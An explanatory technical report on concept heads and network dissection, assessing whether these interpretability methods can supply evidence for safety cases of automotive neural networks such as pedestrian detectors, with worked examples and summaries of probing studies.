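# Concept heads and network dissection: attaching human concepts to neural networks, and whether this supports safety claims

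## What the method proposes and what a safety claim needs

Concept heads and network dissection link everyday words, such as "arm" or "wheel", to what happens inside a trained neural network. A concept head is a small extra model that takes the network's internal signals as input and outputs how strongly a chosen concept is present. Network dissection labels each internal part of the network with the concept it responds to best. Researchers developed both techniques to make image-recognition networks easier to understand. Some safety engineers, mainly in the car industry, now want to use the results as evidence that a network is safe.

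### A requirement with nothing to compare it to

*Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwalbe, 2022) details a typical case, a pedestrian detector in a car that can brake by itself. A camera sends single images of city traffic to a neural network, which outputs a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian or cyclist it finds, with a confidence score. Other software estimates distances and follows the boxes over time, and a voting component decides whether to brake. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them, and if it reports one who is not there, the car brakes needlessly and may be hit from behind.

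Suppose a safety engineer wants to check whether a detector meets the requirement "limbs usually belong to a person", a rule from *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022). The rule matters most when a parked van hides all of a pedestrian except an arm. But the detector has no output for "limb". It takes in a grid of pixels and outputs only a few classes, because people have to label more images for every additional class. Between input and output there are many thousands of numbers, none of which has a name.

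Concept heads are meant to show the engineer whether the network that triggers the brakes has learned anything about limbs. She could not find this out by training a separate limb detector and running it alongside, because that detector would only locate the limbs.

### Units, layers and concepts

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple fixed function. During training, a program runs many labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. A unit is a part of a layer that produces a single number, and its activation is the number it produces for a particular image.

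Most of the image networks discussed here are convolutional. In such a network, a unit, also called a channel or filter, applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations called an activation map. The map roughly keeps the image's layout, so a high value at its top left comes from something at the top left of the image. A layer with 512 channels yields 512 numbers at each grid position, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space.

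Nothing in ordinary training ties a unit to a word. Some units still respond mainly to one recognisable thing, which makes network dissection possible. More often, as Schwalbe's dissertation points out, the network spreads information across units, and one unit helps to encode several things.

The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept broadly, as any notion that people can describe in natural language and attach as a label to an image or part of one. This includes whole scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The concepts of interest for safety work are usually those missing from the network's output, such as body parts in a pedestrian detector. Engineers define these concepts by example. Annotators mark the arms in a set of images, and "arm" then means whatever they marked. If the examples are careless or unbalanced, the concept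 will be poorly defined, even when the word is an ordinary one.

The usual concept head is about as simple as a model can be. It takes the activations *a* at one position of a layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

*s = σ(w · a + b)*

The list of weights *w* is the concept vector, the direction in the layer's space that stands for "arm". The head is kept simple because a large one could learn to find arms by itself from the raw information in the layer, and its success would then reveal little about the network. An assessor would also have to assess the head, so Schwalbe's review recommends models that add little complexity of their own. Network dissection is the extreme case in which *w* has a single non-zero entry, so one unit alone has to represent the concept.

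Heads come in two kinds, which differ in what they can be used to prove. Engineers fit one kind, the post-hoc head, to a finished network. They freeze the network's weights and adjust only *w* and *b*, so the network they examine is identical to the one in the car. This takes comparatively few labelled images, and they can add another concept later without changing the detector. However, a post-hoc head can find a concept that the network encodes but never uses.

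A trained-in head is trained together with the network, so the concept labels also shape the network's weights. The strictest version is the concept bottleneck model, which is built to predict the concepts first and compute its answer only from those predictions. But developers need concept labels during training, and the result is a different network whose performance they have to establish again.

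### Safety cases, and a standard written for code

Manufacturers generally have to justify the claim that a dangerous product is safe enough before they may put it into use. In the car industry, they often do this with a safety case, which *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines as a comprehensive, defensible and valid justification of a system's safety for a given application in a defined operating environment. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A top claim ("this car is acceptably safe on city streets") is split into smaller claims, such as one for each hazard, and these are split again until each rests on evidence such as a test report. Engineers commonly draw a safety case as a tree, using goal structuring notation.

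A result from a concept head would sit at the bottom of such a tree, so its value depends on every link between it and the top.

The tree for a road vehicle normally follows ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in cars. Under it, manufacturers identify hazards, rate them on a scale from A to D, derive safety requirements from them and trace those requirements down to individual pieces of software. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how the standard applies when the software is a trained model. Their central objection is that it presupposes developers can fully specify what a component should do and check each refinement against that specification. In machine learning, a training set replaces the specification, and a training set is always incomplete.

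Better data would not entirely solve this, because a full specification of "pedestrian" may not exist. People seem to recognise such categories partly by rules and partly by examples. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the term "semantic gap" for the resulting difference between what a system is meant to do and what its specification covers. Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications where possible, such as that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. "Limbs usually belong to a person" is also a partial specification, but it is harder to apply in practice. Software can estimate a height from a box and a distance, but it cannot identify limbs from the boxes alone.

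Salay and colleagues also checked the 75 software development techniques that the standard lists, 34 of which concern individual software units. Techniques that treat the component as a closed box, such as testing at boundary values, apply directly. Injecting faults also works, since one can break connections or scramble weights. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through a program together, needs adapting because nobody can read a table of weights that way. The ban on using one variable name for several purposes is irrelevant to a network. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), which draws on workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, is more critical. It concludes that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks, and that code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply.

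The technique-by-technique check seems the more useful of the two verdicts, since it locates much of the damage in inspection. Testing survives, but in a weakened state. A passed test normally counts as evidence about similar inputs as well, and Schwalbe's dissertation notes that a change to an image too small for a person to see can alter a network's output drastically. Weaker tests make it more attractive to look inside, which is precisely where the old methods of looking fail. (The standard itself is moving: ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* has a third edition in draft, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) deals with assurance arguments for AI systems separately.)

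### The proposal of Schwalbe and Schels

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) gives the most explicit early plan for using concept heads to fill this gap. Schwalbe and Schels both worked at the car supplier Continental. The idea goes back to a short research outline, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case of Neural Networks* (Schwalbe and Schmid, 2019), which proposed human concepts as intermediate outputs so that engineers could state requirements in terms of them.

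The 2020 paper begins with a template for the safety case. Leaving out the branch on whether developers followed the prescribed process, and simplifying a little, the tree looks like this:

- The system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Safeguards prevent, detect or mitigate the network faults that remain.
  - Systematic faults in the network are improbable.
    - The network performs safely on a representative test set.
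    - The network is robust against small changes to its input.
    - The network uses the correct concepts and relations.
      - It uses the essential concepts.
      - It reasons sensibly with them.

The last branch, evidence that the network's internal structure is sensible, is unusual. Schwalbe and Schels argue that a safety case needs this evidence because the space of possible images is too complex for testing and robustness checks alone. A structure is sensible if experts judge it helpful or necessary for the task. For example, a network that classifies speed limit signs should be able to tell digits apart.

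Existing kinds of evidence can support the claim about reasoning. Engineers can extract rules from the network and read them, or write rules in advance and then verify or enforce them. For the claim about essential concepts, the researchers who proposed concept heads found mostly visualisations of what a unit responds to and heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network's output. They lacked a numerical measure, which a concept head provides because its output can be scored against labelled images.

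From there they propose a workflow called concept enforcement, in five steps.

1. Identify the concepts and relations that matter for the task. Candidates are those that a generator of synthetic traffic scenes needs, or those that networks for similar tasks already use.
2. Build a formal language out of them.
3. Write rules in that language. Some express physical plausibility ("pedestrians usually don't fly") and some express hierarchy ("a head usually belongs to a pedestrian"). Others state guarantees, for instance that detection works equally well for any colour of clothing.
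4. Verify the rules automatically with solvers, programs that try to prove a statement about a network for every input in some set or else to find a counterexample.
5. If a rule fails, enforce it by retraining the network on the counterexamples or by adding a penalty for breaking the rule to the training objective.

The paper's second plan is to split the network into smaller ones, because the effort of arguing for a network's safety grows exponentially with its size, according to earlier work that Schwalbe and Schels cite. They would find the concepts the network has learned and delete weak connections. They would then cut the network at a layer whose outputs people can interpret, retrain the parts where necessary and assess each part separately. In a network that steers a car directly from camera images, the cut might fall between describing the surroundings and planning the path.

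Salay and colleagues had already raised a problem for any plan that relies on extracting meaningful parts from a trained network. Any such parts are a by-product of training, and a slightly different training set can rearrange them arbitrarily. Splitting the network and keeping the pieces might avoid this problem for one version of the software, but after a full retraining, someone would have to search for the concepts and cutting points again.

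Schwalbe and Schels tested very little of this. Their one experiment fits heads for digits to a small traffic-sign classifier. They propose enforcement, splitting and formal verification of concept rules, but test none of them. They expect that enforcement need not reduce accuracy, based on other people's results with related training methods. Two years later, a footnote in Schwalbe's dissertation still describes the enforcement scheme as only a proposal without experimental verification.

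The reasoning also has a gap that experiments on digits could not close. The tree depends on the claim that the network *uses* the essential concepts, but a head's score measures how well a concept can be *read* from a layer. Schwalbe and Schels move quickly from the second to the first when they write that a network "naturally internally represents and uses concepts". They mention a measure of influence, the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along the concept vector, but they report no results with it.

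### Four conditions

If one follows the tree upwards from a concept head to the claim that the car is safe, four things have to be true along the way:

1. The head or label reads the concept correctly.
2. The network's decision depends on the concept.
3. The checked rule holds on inputs beyond those tested.
4. Keeping the rule makes the system safer.

This report orders the requirements this way to sort the evidence. The list is not from Schwalbe and Schels, but it spells out the assumptions behind their tree. The claim about essential concepts requires that the concepts be read correctly and that the network actually depend on them. The claim about sensible reasoning requires a rule that holds in general, and concluding that there are fewer hazards also requires that the rule be a good one. The pedestrian detector can fail any one of these requirements while appearing to meet the others.

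Suppose engineers fitted the arm head on images in which almost every arm hangs next to a visible torso. The head may have learned to respond to torsos instead. If a pedestrian then steps out from behind a van with only an arm showing, the head's output could stay near zero while the detector also misses the person. The rule "if there is a limb, there is a person" counts as satisfied whenever the head detects no limb, so the check would record no violation in exactly the situation the requirement is for. A head that also responds to branches would cause false alarms, which are a nuisance, but at least people notice them.

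Now suppose the arm head is accurate but the detector ignores arms. Schwalbe's dissertation gives the example of a network that has come to rely on street lights because pedestrians often wait near them. In ordinary test images, arms, people and street lights appear together, so the rule holds. At a crossing without street lights, the network misses the pedestrian even though its layers contain information about the arm. Schwalbe and colleagues also propose comparing the head's output with the detector's boxes while the car is driving and raising an alarm if a limb has no detected person nearby. This monitor can help as a second check even if the detector never uses arms, but it doesn't support the claim that the detector reasons sensibly.

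A rule can also hold on every image in a daytime test set and fail in rain at night. Formal verification is meant to address this by proving that the rule holds for all inputs in a set, which someone must first define mathematically. This is possible for the set of images that differ from a given image by at most a fixed amount per pixel, but not for the set of street scenes containing an arm because, as Schwalbe's dissertation acknowledges, no one has a specification of which pixel arrays are realistic images. The proof also covers only the output of the arm head, so whether it applies to actual arms again depends on how accurately the head detects them.

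Finally, a detector could obey the rule everywhere and still be dangerous. Schwalbe's dissertation considers, among other errors, a network that draws a single box around two people. Every limb then lies inside a person box, so the detector satisfies the rule, but the car tracks only one pedestrian. A detector that drew one huge person box over every image would also satisfy it. Enforcing the rule could even make the detector more dangerous. The rule includes the word "usually" because shop-window dummies and the people pictured in advertisements on the backs of buses also have arms. A network trained hard to find a person behind every arm may make the car brake for an advertisement when another car is close behind.

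## How concept heads are built and how well they read concepts

Engineers can measure the first of the four conditions more directly than the others, and they have a fairly settled method for testing whether an arm head finds arms. Much of it comes from *Net2Vec* (2018), by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi of the University of Oxford. Earlier researchers had matched concepts to single filters. Fong and Vedaldi argued that this favours concepts that are easy to interpret but untypical of how a network encodes things, so they fitted weighted combinations of filters instead.

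### Fitting and scoring a head

Suppose an engineer wants an arm head for the pedestrian detector. She would proceed roughly like this:

1. She picks a layer. Early layers mostly carry colours and textures and later ones carry objects and their parts, but nobody knows the best layer in advance, so she tries several.
2. She collects images in which annotators have marked the arm pixels, together with images that contain no arms.
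3. She freezes the network, runs the images through it and stores the layer's activation maps.
4. She fits one weight per channel and a constant, and applies the same weights at every position of the map. Programmers call this a 1×1 convolution.
5. She enlarges the coarse grid of sums to the size of the image by interpolation, squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, and marks every pixel above 0.5.
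6. She compares the marked pixels with the annotators' marks on images that she held back from the fitting.

A researcher who just needs to know whether an image contains an arm somewhere can fit an ordinary linear classifier to the whole layer's activations. This requires only a yes-or-no label for each image. TCAV, a method for estimating a concept's influence on the network's output, uses this approach.

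Here is step 4 with small numbers. Let the layer have three channels, and let the fitting produce *w* = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and *b* = −2. At a position with activations (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), the sum is 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.0. The squeezing function turns that into about 0.73, and the head marks the position as arm. At a neighbouring position with activations (0.5, 1.0, 1.0), the sum is −1.75 and the output is about 0.15, so the position stays unmarked. (The 0.73 is only a score. Treating it as a probability in a logical rule requires calibration first.)

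To find the weights, an optimiser reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the head's outputs are from the annotators' marks. *Net2Vec* uses a weighted cross-entropy, summed over all pixels:

*L = −Σ [ α · M · log s + (1 − α) · (1 − M) · log(1 − s) ]*

*M* is 1 for a pixel inside an arm and 0 elsewhere, *s* is the head's output at that pixel, and 1 − *α* is the average share of an image that the concept fills. If arms fill 2% of an image on average, each arm pixel gets a weight of 0.98 and every other pixel 0.02. Without the weights, a head could reach a low loss by marking nothing, since almost every pixel lies outside an arm.

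The usual score is set IoU, which adds up the overlaps over the whole test set before dividing. With *P* for the pixels that the head marks:

*set IoU = Σ |M ∩ P| / Σ |M ∪ P|*

Suppose a head is tested on two images. In the first, a nearby pedestrian's arm covers 400 pixels, and the head marks 500, of which 300 are correct, so the union is 600. In the second, a distant pedestrian's arm covers 40 pixels, and the head marks 60, of which 10 are correct, so the union is 90. Set IoU is (300 + 10) / (600 + 90), or 0.45. If the head marked nothing in the second image, it would miss the distant arm completely, yet the score would rise to 300 / 640, or 0.47. Large, close objects dominate the sum, which makes the score difficult to use in an argument about pedestrians.

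### One filter or a combination

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, compared fitted combinations of filters with the best single filter in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The combination scored higher for most of the 682 concepts with marked pixels, by up to 0.4 in set IoU. They also tested heads that only classified whole images, on 1,189 concepts, where the combination improved accuracy by up to 50 percentage points.

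The number of filters a concept needs varies a lot. The last convolutional layer has 256 filters, but accuracy on whole images levelled off at around 40 to 50 on average. For marking pixels, results for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving with more filters. Results for "bird" and "cow" were best with a few filters and then got slightly worse, and those for "TV monitor" got much worse, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to overfitting.

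The combination of filters performed worse than the single filter for a fair number of concepts. Nearly all of these either had very few labelled examples or filled only around 1% of an image. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has a map of 13 by 13 positions, so a concept that small, such as a distant pedestrian's arm, covers fewer than two of them.

### Digits on traffic signs

Schwalbe and Schels ran one experiment for their safety-case proposal, and it shows how much a concept head's score can depend on how the head is fitted. They trained a small classifier on 15 classes of German traffic signs, scaled to 48 by 48 pixels, and it reached 98.2% accuracy. Then they fitted heads for the digits on the speed limit signs, using the third of the classifier's four convolutional blocks.

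A 1×1 head did not work here, because a single position covers too little of the sign. The lower halves of a "3" and a "5" look the same. So they gave the head a window three positions wide and four high, and trained it to predict whether the window's centre was also the centre of the digit. They scored it with a version of set IoU that adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For some heads they pretrained the weights, by first fitting them as a plain classifier on cut-out windows, half with the digit and half without. These are mean scores over ten runs for the digit "3":

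| Loss | With pretraining | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Overlap of digit pixels and of background pixels | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| Smooth set IoU, used directly as a loss | 0.264 | 0.325 |

The lowest score, 0.011, came from a variant of the third loss without pretraining. The network, layer and digit were the same in every test, so the differences in score come from the head alone. An engineer who had tried only cross-entropy without pretraining might have concluded that the classifier does not represent the digit "3". A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. Rejecting networks for low scores in a safety case would mean rejecting some only because their concept heads were badly fitted.

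The high score is not easy to interpret either. The pretrained weights classified 91% of the cut-out windows correctly on average, which sounds much better than 0.473. The scores in the table are also computed after a step that widens the head's output to roughly the size of a digit. Without that step, and with the output cut to yes or no, the score of the pretrained head in the last row drops from 0.264 to 0.047. Scores from two papers are hard to compare unless both treat the output the same way.

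### Arms and legs in larger networks

Digits on a sign are flat and upright and barely vary in position. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, moved on from digits to legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes, and to bigger networks. These were two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and Mask R-CNN, a large object detector of the general type a car might use.

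With the original *Net2Vec* settings, heads for object parts averaged a set IoU below 0.05. Schwalbe noticed that a head can achieve this by marking every pixel, so the published scores were not evidence that the heads had located the parts. A head that marks every pixel scores the share of pixels that the concept fills, which is a few percent for a body part. In the two-image example, such a head marks all 20,000 pixels, including all 440 arm pixels, and scores 440 / 20,000, or 0.022.

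The weighted loss probably contributes to this. With the weights set as above, the loss is lowest if the head marks every pixel that is likelier than an average pixel to belong to an arm, and that can include most of a person and some of the pavement. Schwalbe replaced it with the Dice loss, which measures overlap directly:

*Dice loss = 1 − 2 · Σ (M · s) / (Σ M + Σ s)*

If arms fill 2% of an image, a head that marks the whole image gets a Dice loss of 0.96, close to the worst value of 1. She also switched the optimiser to Adam, cut the number of images per training step from 64 to 8 and raised the learning rate tenfold. She dropped a filtering step that kept only the strongest 0.5% of activations. This step had required loading the whole dataset's activations into memory, and leaving it out made no noticeable difference.

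With these settings, the heads clearly located body parts, except for hands and feet in the two classifiers. Mask R-CNN did much better than either classifier. Her labels were rough, though, because the image dataset she used, MS COCO, marks people's joints but doesn't outline their limbs. She drew thick lines between the joints and labeled them as arms or legs.

Schwalbe then used the heads for two checks on the networks. In the similarity check, she compared the concept vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. As one would hope, the vector for hand was close to the one for arm, foot was close to leg, and eye was furthest from the rest. This is only a mild plausibility check. Hands are attached to arms in nearly every photograph, so two heads that had both learned to mark "somewhere along the upper limb" would also pass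 it.

The check for size invariance is closer to a real hazard, because a network that encoded the small arms of distant pedestrians differently, or hardly at all, would have a dangerous blind spot. Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between joints, assuming a real height of 1.7 metres. She could do this for about 46% of the annotated people, and sorted them into "far", "middle" and "close". Heads trained on all sizes did about equally well on each group, after she allowed for set IoU's heavier penalty for errors on small objects. Heads trained on one size did no better on that size than these general heads, and sometimes did worse. In the best layers, their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the general head's vector, with the "far" vector deviating most. She concluded that the networks mostly use one representation for all sizes.

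That seems right for the sizes she tested. But she left out people smaller than about a fifth of the image, and distant pedestrians are often smaller than that. The allowance for the measure is also a matter of judgement, and it could mask a moderate weakness on distant people.

### What a good score can hide

Schwalbe's review treats a head's prediction performance as a proxy for how well the layer encodes the concept. The proxy can fail in several ways even when the fitting succeeds.

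A head that scores well may have learned the task itself rather than read the concept from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on ELMo, a language model, with heads that predict each word's part of speech. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A head can only solve this task by memorising the assignments. A linear head scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network used as the head scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 for the linear head and 4.5 for the small network.

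The best argument for keeping heads linear is that the more complex head was only a tenth of a point more accurate but memorised far more. Even so, the linear head still scored a substantial 71.2% on random labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With linear heads, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was much more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

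*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a head's success on the control task may be partly due to the layer it reads, because the random tag depends on the word and the layer may well encode which word it is. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the case at hand. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels, and on two tasks the control heads stay at the baseline while the real heads reach almost 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests heads that could do well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning the model is. Its control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real heads still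 outperform the control heads, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect head scores 1.

Control tasks that use random labels cannot expose an "arm" head that responds to torsos, because random labels correlate with nothing. Such a head would do well on "arm" and badly on random labels, so it would have high selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is therefore too strong a conclusion.

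In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied the effect of correlated concepts directly, using 148 kinds of object and ResNet50, a common image classifier. For "horse", they fitted a normal head on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until they had 50 false positives, and fitted a new head to distinguish those from other images without horses, so none of the new head's training images contained a horse. Heads built this way were right about the real concepts 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for normal heads and 50% for guessing.

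Their visualisations suggest that the normal head for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and that the one for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to check for sky. The concept vectors of the two sorts of head had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between normal heads for "sink" and "toilet". This similarity is harder to interpret, because the normal head was used to select the images for the other one, and some false alarms may have shared real features with a horse, such as four legs. The 74% is still damaging, because anyone who accepts a head for being right about three times in four could be accepting one that was never trained on the concept.

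Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that heads improve when they are trained to match the object's outline and when they use the same weights at every position. This supports using *Net2Vec*-type heads rather than whole-image classifiers. With outline training, the "car" head responded more to shiny metal and less to the road.

The direction can also be unstable. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues fitted each head 15 times from different starting conditions in six networks and measured how similar the resulting vectors were. In the object detector YOLOv5, heads that first average each channel over the image gave similar vectors, with mean cosine similarities between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the layer. For heads with a separate weight for every position, the means ranged from 0.35 to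 0.71. In one layer, such heads separated legs, heads and torsos very well, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.94, but their vectors had a mean similarity of only 0.66, an angle of almost 50 degrees. Heads can therefore be accurate even when their directions differ between runs, and any later test that pushes the network along "the" arm direction would give different results depending on the run.

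They recommend at least 40 to 60 examples per concept, because adding more barely improved stability. This advice is less certain for the detectors, whose examples were cut-out body parts pasted onto random noise. This removes misleading backgrounds but also the difficulties of a street scene.

*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose a layer by fitting a head at every layer and comparing the results. It also uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label which images contain a concept. This saves annotators' time, but any consistent labelling error becomes part of the concept's definition.

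### When the inputs change

A car will drive on streets that no annotator has seen, so a concept head has to work on inputs that differ from its training examples. Most recent evidence on this comes from language models, where heads detect, for example, whether a user's request is harmful.

In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) deliberately made style correlate with harm in their training data. In 95% of cases, harmful requests were phrased as role-play or hypotheticals, while harmless ones were direct. A linear head on the small chat model Gemma-2B recognised harmful requests with 94.5% accuracy when the test data followed the same pattern. But the head had mostly learned to recognise the phrasing, so its accuracy fell to 70.8% when style no longer correlated with harm, and to 46.5%, slightly worse than chance, when the pattern was reversed.

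Their remedy fits one direction that all styles share, plus a correction for each style. The shared direction alone scored 91.0%, 86.8% and 81.5% in the same three tests, and on a separate dataset it scored 79.7%, compared with 65.7% for the ordinary head. The remedy works only if someone has identified and labelled the misleading feature, and street scenes could have many such features. A 95% correlation is also extreme, and one would expect smaller drops from data that was not deliberately skewed.

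However, performance can drop on ordinary data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that told true statements from false ones but failed on something as simple as negation. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), heads that rate language learners' texts did 37.9% worse on text collections outside their training data, apparently because they relied on topics and languages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's heads for its Gemini models perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

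When a head fails like this, the layer may still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies heads that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Heads fitted on other tasks did worse, but heads fitted separately to each task still did well, so the layer kept the information and encoded it differently from task to task. This only partly helps an engineer, because she cannot refit the arm head for a situation she hasn't foreseen.

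Concept signals can also be patchy within a single input. In a write-up for DebugML, Goldberg, Kim, Stein and Wong show an image in which the "person" direction activates on an animal, and others in which the "car" direction barely activates on much of a car. Their models split an image or text into small pieces, and they found that the strongest 5 to 10% of activations were far more reliable than the rest. Counting only those activations raised F1 scores by up to 0.14.

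Updates to the network itself seem to harm concept heads less. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted heads for unsafe requests to four language models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the heads hardly got worse. Their AUC, the chance that a head ranks a random unsafe request above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the requests used for fitting, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a new set. This suggests that old heads can remain useful after retraining, at least for successors that start from the same base model, but it is little evidence of how well they handle new kinds of input.

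### From reading to using

A head can therefore meet condition 1 for a particular concept, layer and range of inputs, but a high score on a convenient test set doesn't show that it has. For the arm head, the engineer would want a linear head that marks pixels, a comparison with a baseline that marks everything, separate scores for distant people, and several fitting runs. Above all, she would want test images that break the usual correlations, with arms sticking out from behind vans and torsos with hidden arms. None of the studies of body parts described here included such a test.

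Even if the head passed all of this, condition 2 would still be unresolved. Removing a post-hoc head does not change any of the detector's bounding boxes, so the head's score cannot show whether the detector uses the concept.

In one experiment by Karlekar and colleagues, how accurately a head read a concept did not indicate whether its direction could change the model's output. The language model GPT-2 must track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural to get its verbs right. They fitted a linear head that read this number with 93.2% accuracy, then altered the activations along the concept vector to make the model choose the wrong verb form, such as "are" after "the boy". The correct form remained about 19 times as likely as the wrong one. They also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for plural and singular subjects. On test sentences without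 the misleading correlation from training, this direction read the number no better than chance, but altering the activations along it made the wrong verb form more likely than the correct one.

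## How network dissection labels single units

A concept head can draw on every unit in a layer, whereas network dissection examines one unit at a time, without fitting anything. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. It treats each unit of a trained network as a detector and finds which everyday concept the unit detects best. Like a head's score, the label is evidence for condition 1 only, because it describes what the unit responds to and not what the rest of the network does with that response.

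### The algorithm

The method needs images in which people have already labelled many concepts. Bau and colleagues built the Broden dataset for this by merging five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

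Labelling a unit then takes six steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the frozen network and store the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the unit's threshold, the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotators' masks by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. Compute the set IoU between the marked pixels and the mask of each concept. For a texture, the sums include only images with texture labels, and likewise for the other categories.
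6. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. Otherwise it gets no label.

Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by counting the distinct concepts that have at least one detector, so ten units for "dog" add only one to the count.

Here is the calculation for a five-by-five-pixel image. The numbers are a unit's activations after step 3, and a *w* marks each pixel that annotators labelled as wheel.

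```
0    1    1    0    0
1    3    5    4    1
1    5    8w   6w   2w
0    4    6w   5w   1w
0    1    2w   1w   0w
```

Suppose the unit's threshold is 4.5. Its activation exceeds the threshold at six pixels, nine pixels belong to the wheel, and four pixels meet both conditions. The union is 6 + 9 − 4 = 11 pixels, so the IoU is 4/11, or about 0.36.

The score covers the whole dataset, not just this image, where the unit looks like a decent wheel detector. If, in the other images, the unit is active on 40 pixels without a wheel and misses 60 wheel pixels, the IoU drops to 4 / (11 + 40 + 60), or 0.036. The unit then counts as uninterpretable unless its IoU with another concept is above 0.04. With 20 stray pixels instead of 40, the score would be 4/91, or 0.044, and the same unit would count as a wheel detector. Bau and colleagues do not justify the value 0.04, but they report that other cut-offs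 change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

### What the units respond to

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the interpretable units by layer for AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. These units were selected by human judgement instead of the IoU cut-off. Three people independently wrote short descriptions of the image regions that activate each unit most. The researchers kept the most common description or, if all three disagreed, the most confident one. A unit counted as interpretable if raters then judged that description valid.

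| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for nearly all interpretable units in the first layer, while objects dominate the last. The automatic labels follow the same pattern. Parts are rare in every layer, so an engineer looking for an arm unit may not find one.

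Networks also differ in how many distinct concepts the units in their last convolutional layer detect. ResNet had detectors for the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet led partly because it has far more units that could match a concept, but relative to the size of the layer, VGG came first. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors at almost the same accuracy, but going on to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

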